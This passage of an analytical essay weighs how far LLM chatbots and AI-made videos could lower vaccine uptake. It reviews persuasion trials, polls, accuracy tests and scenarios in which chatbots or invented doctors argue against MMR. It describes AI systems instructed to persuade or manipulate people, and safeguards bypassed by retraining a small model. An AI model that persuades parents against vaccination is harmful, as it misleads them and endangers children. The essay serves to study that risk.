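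Safeguards like those of GPT-5.2 can't prevent all misuse, because an antivaccine group could retrain a small LLM that has none. The trials of AI conversations about vaccines used versions of GPT-4, so their results may understate how much current models can persuade people for or against vaccination.

#### How long the effects last

Whether conversations with AI have a lasting effect seems to depend on the subject. Sehgal and colleagues note that in earlier research, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but the effect of their own chatbots on HPV vaccination plans was gone within 45 days. One possible reason is that people can stop believing a conspiracy theory once its main argument fails, whereas they have to keep to a plan to vaccinate through weeks of delay, cost and other people's opinions. Human counselling of new parents in Quebec, by contrast,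 was followed by higher vaccination seven months later, although families in that early study were not randomly assigned.

Conversations with AI also don't seem to make people much better at judging new claims. The dialogues in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* did not lastingly improve this skill. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a trial in three countries, found an immediate improvement of only about 0.1 standard deviations in telling true claims from false ones. A parent who discusses one vaccine myth with a chatbot may therefore be no better at judging the next one.

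### Whether AI could put parents off as easily

The conspiracy experiments give little reason to think that LLMs can persuade people only of what is true. If an LLM can raise an undecided parent's intention to vaccinate by ten points, it may also be able to lower it by a similar amount. But an LLM arguing against vaccination would not simply produce the reverse of the vaccine results.

The Chinese chatbot raised bookings without changing parents' willingness to vaccinate, and a reminder to book an appointment has no obvious anti-vaccine equivalent. The chatbot's success is therefore weak evidence of what an LLM could achieve by arguing against the vaccine. The two trials that changed intention are a better guide to the potential harm, but neither showed a change in vaccinations.

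Dissuasion may still change behaviour more easily than persuasion does. A Chinese mother who becomes keener on the HPV vaccine has to find a clinic with stock, pay and take her daughter there, while one who becomes less keen only has to do nothing. Where vaccination is the default, such as when a school requires the vaccine or the family doctor announces that it is due, a parent with new doubts must object or fill in a form. The same fall in intention would then probably prevent fewer vaccinations.

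How much a conversation can change people's intentions also depends on where they start. Most people in Sehgal's and Xu's trials began with low or moderate intentions to vaccinate, which had plenty of room to rise. Most American parents already have their children vaccinated against measles, so their intentions would have plenty of room to fall if an LLM argued against MMR. Habit might protect many of these parents, but a majority of Americans were unsure about the claim that MMR causes autism, and uncertain people changed their beliefs readily in the conspiracy experiments.

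An antivaccine conversation would do less harm if its effect also disappeared within 45 days. The effect of a conversation during pregnancy would wear off long before the child's first MMR dose, but a conversation on the evening before the appointment could matter a great deal. Repeated conversations or a search for supporting stories might sustain the doubt, but no trial has tested this.

#### Resistance to manipulation

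A short warning may also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with an LLM instructed to change their minds. Without a warning, attitudes moved by about eight points out of 100. They moved about half as much when people had first read that LLMs can be instructed to persuade or manipulate. General trust in AI hardly changed.

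Someone who builds a chatbot to mislead parents won't display such a warning, so people would need to have learned it elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the warning still works weeks later, and it might also make a health department's own chatbot less effective. A plain label saying AI wrote something is less useful. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review, reports that such labels don't reliably make people doubt false content or keep them from sharing it.

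There is some evidence that people are harder to manipulate about health than about other subjects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared health, finance and public policy, and found AI manipulation least effective in health. The comparison group read information cards instead of talking to an LLM, and the health cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the result. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views used for finance.

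Estimating how much harm an antivaccine chatbot would add also requires comparing it with existing antivaccine websites, videos and books, as well as with no message at all. Official text matched or outperformed the chatbots that argued for HPV vaccination. If good antivaccine material likewise matches or outperforms an antivaccine chatbot, the chatbot may do little extra harm among parents who would have found that material anyway. The extra harm would then come mainly from the chatbot's effect on parents who would never have read such material.

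## Whether cheap AI content would reach people it could persuade

To do much extra harm, AI content would have to reach parents who don't already see antivaccine material. Low cost doesn't guarantee that, because someone who can produce a million articles still has to get people to look at them.

### Why cheaper content may change little

Felix Simon, a communication researcher, makes this argument with Altay and Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), which calls fears about AI and misinformation "overblown". They argue that extra supply spreads further only if people want more misinformation than they can find, and they see no such shortage. False stories are free, and many already go unnoticed. Somebody who distrusts vaccines doesn't need a particular new story, because almost any tale of harm supports the same view. Attention is also limited, so a new post mostly takes views from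 other posts.

They apply similar reasoning to quality. If most people rarely see misinformation, they won't notice that it has improved. AI can also improve reliable news, which people see far more often. They estimate that misinformation would gain the advantage only if AI increased its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased that of reliable content. Tailoring a message to each reader doesn't help misinformation overcome this either, because the difficult part is still reaching the reader.

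Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. They also set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could befriend many people and then mislead them. Simon and Altay later made the same main argument about election campaigns in *Generative AI and elections*.

### What AI can do besides write more

One reply is that people can see misinformation without wanting it. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that people come across health content without looking for it, and that even individual creators can now make fluent material very cheaply for a particular audience in many languages. A mother who watches a video about teething may next get one about vaccines.

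Extra supply could matter most in languages that have little health content. LLMs can already answer health questions in Somali, Swahili and Hausa, the main language of Kano, though *CLINIC* (2025), a test of health answers in 15 languages, found large differences between models. But people who correct false claims can use the same technology. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) describes an attempt in India to reach women whom written fact-checks miss.

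AI can also imitate doctors. Gavi's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* notes that accounts like this use the look and language of medical authority, and that viewers can't reliably check who is behind them. Anyone can now make a video of an invented doctor, while the rumour that stopped polio vaccination in Kano came from a real physician. But patients don't have the history with an invented doctor that they have with their family doctor.

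The argument from limited attention is weakest for search results, because a father who types in a question about MMR is already paying attention. If AI-made pages or videos fill the top results, what he sees depends largely on supply.

### AI-made health content and its audience

AI-made health videos get large audiences. In July 2026 Hallam, a British marketing agency, reported finding AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos on TikTok (The Next Web, *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*). For the search term "health tips", the share was 84%, including videos made only partly with AI (Patient Safety Learning). Hallam took the 50 most popular videos for each search term, and the leading ones averaged 2.5 million views, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

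These figures cover popular search results, not everything people watch, and TikTok objects that they come from a marketing agency with commercial interests. Videos made with AI also aren't necessarily false. News reports quote false claims about microwaved plastic, deodorant and a painkiller made from Coca-Cola and onion, but none about vaccines.

The Spanish investigation *From Doctors to Healers* (Maldita.es, 2026) identified 232 Facebook accounts that post AI-made health advice in English or Spanish and have a combined 81.5 million followers. Some of the accounts claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause "turbo cancers", but vaccines are not the investigation's main subject, and many of its examples are about foods that supposedly cure disease. The accounts exist to sell supplements, guides and books, so their owners have no particular reason to concentrate on vaccines. Follower counts exaggerate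 reach, because one person can follow several accounts and miss most of their posts. One example, in which an invented doctor recommends four fruits that "starve" cancer, had about 19,000 views.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) assessed 112 items that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated as possibly AI-made. Politics featured in 71 of them and health in ten. The paper judged that 66 of the 112 had little or no potential to cause harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim. Full Fact chooses what to check, so the sample can't show how common AI-made health claims are.

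Two studies of the social network X compare AI-made posts with other misleading posts, using posts that users had flagged through Community Notes, a system for adding corrections. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) classified more than 150,000 posts with images or videos. AI had generated 16% of the images and 13% of the videos, and its share was growing. Real images and videos with misleading captions were still far more common, at 60% of the images and 76% of the videos.

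Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) found in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* that AI-made misleading posts were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, even though they came more often from small accounts. They were over-represented among the 1% of posts that drew the most reactions, by a factor of about 1.6 for images and 1.25 for videos. This is evidence against the claim that reach is as hard to get as before, since a striking fake can find an audience its creator didn't have. But the AI-made posts were more often entertainment, and people judged them less believable and less harmful than other misleading posts.

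If AI had greatly increased exposure to vaccine myths, more Americans should have heard them. KFF (2026) polled 2,480 American adults in May and found that 66% had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 65% in June 2023. The share who thought it was definitely or probably true was 26%, compared with 24% in 2023. Both differences are within the margin of error.

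The figures for other myths have changed more, though not all in the same direction. Between April 2025 and May 2026, the share of people who had heard that mRNA vaccines change DNA fell from 45% to 36%. Belief that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus rose from 20% in June 2023 to 27% in May 2026, but nearly all of that increase had happened by January 2025. These polls don't suggest that a surge in AI content has exposed the public to claims it hadn't heard before. They could miss an increase in repetition, because respondents were asked whether they had heard a claim, not how often.

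### Campaigns that have to start the conversation

People can come across a video in their feed without looking for it, but a chatbot conversation requires them to reply. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people reply. Its first experiment tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. A chatbot conversation and a three-minute video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about five points of that remained after five weeks.

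Those participants were in a paid survey. The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that even if the advertisement reached half of all American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and change about 57,000 people's minds.

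They put the cost of each person persuaded at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertisements. That comparison depends heavily on their assumption that an advertisement has only 1% of its survey effect in real life, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The typical expert they consulted suggested 14% for advertisements, which would reduce the $100 to about $7. At that figure, an antivaccine group would persuade far more people per dollar by buying video advertisements than by advertising a chatbot.

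### Chatbots that people consult

A chatbot that people already use doesn't need to find an audience, because they start the conversation. KFF found that 29% of American adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. Another 31% did so occasionally. Many of them probably ask about a rash or a prescription, so the share who discuss vaccines must be smaller.

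People who often use AI for health information are more likely to believe vaccine myths. KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026) reports that 35% of people who use AI this way at least weekly thought it was true that the MMR vaccine had been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never do. The pattern held for most of the other myths, and it remained after adjustment for age, race and ethnicity, education, party and insurance.

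This doesn't show that chatbots cause the beliefs. A mother who already suspects that MMR causes autism has more reason to ask a chatbot about it than one who has never worried. People without a doctor they trust may turn to chatbots instead, and 39% of them believed the autism claim, compared with 24% of other people. Heavy chatbot users may also be heavy users of social media, where the gap was even larger (37% compared with 16%). People answered the survey only once, so the results can't be adjusted for what they believed before they began using AI.

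Changes over time can't show whether using AI caused the 15-point gap in belief either. Weekly use of AI for health information rose from 13% of adults to 20% in about two years. Even if using AI caused the whole gap, those extra users would have raised belief among all adults by only about one point, too little for a poll of this size to detect.

Most parents who believe the autism claim still keep their children up to date on vaccines. In the same poll, 22% of parents had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, and 57% of them thought the claim was true. Among parents who had kept their children up to date, 30% thought it was true. Because this second group is much larger, it contains about two-thirds of all the parents who believed the claim.

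The people most open to persuasion are probably the 31% of adults whom KFF places in a "mixed middle". They thought some of the poll's four myths were true and others false, and were unsure about at least two. A popular chatbot might reassure them if it is accurate, or put them off vaccination if it is misleading.

#### How accurately chatbots answer vaccine questions

Popular chatbots mostly give correct answers about vaccines. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested the free versions of four chatbots in March 2026 with 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish. Gemini got 98% right, DeepSeek 97%, Copilot 92% and ChatGPT 86%. Some of the errors were about the Polish vaccination schedule and would rarely frighten anyone. But ChatGPT and Copilot also answered incorrectly when asked whether the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines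 has long-term side effects, and all four chatbots got the same question about the chickenpox vaccine wrong.

Parents ask chatbots open-ended questions, and may phrase them in a way that invites agreement. Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, based many of their questions on a scale that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies. In February 2025 they found no invented facts or wrong figures in the answers of four chatbots, all of which stayed neutral or favoured vaccination. But the answers were hard to read, with average reading levels at or above that of an American 16-year-old's schoolwork. In *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*, nine experts rated ChatGPT-4o's answers highly for accuracy (8.9) but poorly for citing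 sources (4.5), so a doubtful parent would find them hard to check.

*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test in which a University of Pennsylvania centre asked ChatGPT for help with refusing a vaccine. When asked what to tell a doctor in support of that decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence on each worry. It did find a local practice that accepts unvaccinated children. It also stated that the best evidence shows no link between the measles vaccine and autism. The CDC had rewritten its web page to cast doubt on this nearly a year earlier, so ChatGPT had not simply adopted the agency's new wording.

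None of these tests included a long conversation with a worried parent, in which a chatbot might gradually start to agree with the parent. But the results make it less likely that chatbots' ordinary answers explain the gap in the KFF poll. For parents who would otherwise search social media, asking a chatbot may well be better.

### A scenario for a whole country

The formula for false stories also works for AI content if we count only the change in intention that lasts until the appointment. This table applies it to MMR vaccination in the United States, assuming that half of any such change becomes action. That share is probably too high where schools require the vaccine.

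| Scenario | Share of parents reached | Lasting fall in intention | Fall in uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An antivaccine chatbot, advertised to every parent** | 0.9% | 5 points | 0.02 points |
| **An AI-made antivaccine video, seen once** | 60% | 0.2 points | 0.06 points |
| **Popular chatbots all start to argue against MMR** | 29% | 5 points | 0.7 points |

The 0.9% is the response to Chen's advertisement, and the five points are the effect on political opinions that remained after five weeks. No trial has measured either figure for an antivaccine chatbot. For the video, 60% is the share of adults who ever use social media for health information, according to KFF. The 0.2 points are 14% of Allen's 1.5 points for one piece of vaccine misinformation, a reduction the typical expert suggested for advertisements. In the last row, 29% is the share of adults who use AI for health information at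 least monthly, with the generous assumption that all of them ask about MMR.

For conversations, the result depends mainly on how many parents talk to the chatbot. The first and last rows differ only in that number, and their results differ by a factor of about 32. The share of the change that becomes action can at most double, from a half to one. The video's reach can't double, so its result depends mainly on how much each viewing changes people's minds and how often they see such videos. The lasting effect might also be zero in every row, as it seemed to be 45 days after the chatbot conversations about HPV vaccination, and then reach wouldn't matter.

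National uptake would fall by one percentage point only if parents' average intention to vaccinate fell by two points and stayed there until their children's appointments. That could happen if 40% of parents had a conversation that lowered their intention by a lasting five points. The advertised chatbot could not cause such a fall, because only 0.9% of parents would talk to it. Even if all of them had planned to vaccinate and then refused, uptake would fall by less than one point.

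Videos could do it if the 60% of parents they reach each saw about 17, an average of ten per parent nationwide. Every viewing would have to be as effective as the first, and the videos could not simply replace similar material parents would have seen anyway.

 

The required two-point fall is close to the 2.28 points that Allen's team estimated for all the unflagged vaccine-sceptical links on Facebook in early 2021. AI-made videos would therefore need about as much influence as all those links combined, in addition to what parents already see, and the effect would have to last.

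One percentage point of uptake is about 37,000 children in each year's American kindergarten intake.

### The same scenario for one small community

National averages can hide a serious local fall. Imagine a community with 1,000 young children, whose parents share a minority language and a few messaging groups. MMR uptake is 92%, so 80 children are unvaccinated. Somebody posts a video in the groups in which an invented doctor, speaking the parents' language, warns against the vaccine. Suppose that 80% of parents see it and that their intention falls by a lasting ten points, because friends repeat the warning and few rebuttals exist in that language. If half of the change becomes action:

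0.80 × (−10 points) × 0.5 = −4 percentage points

Uptake falls to 88%, and the number of unvaccinated children rises from 80 to 120. That could be enough to turn one imported measles case into a large outbreak, but national uptake would fall by only about 0.001 percentage points. With reach already at 80%, the result now depends most on the lasting change in intention. If that change were two points instead of ten, eight more children would miss the vaccine, rather than 40.

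The cost of producing the messages would hardly limit such a campaign. *Tailored Truths* (2025) estimates that an LLM could debate everyone in a town of up to 50,000 people for about $50, if all of them were reachable online. But if they responded as people did to Chen's advertisement, only about 440 would talk with the LLM. To reach most of a community, a campaign would probably need access to the community's own groups, and therefore help from someone the members know.

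Activists who target a small community can do great damage without AI. Among Somali families in Minnesota, MMR uptake at age two fell from 92% for children born in 2004 to about 42% a decade later, after parents became worried about autism and antivaccine activists visited the community. AI could make it worthwhile for outsiders to target many more groups of that size. It could also help a local clinic answer parents in their own language.
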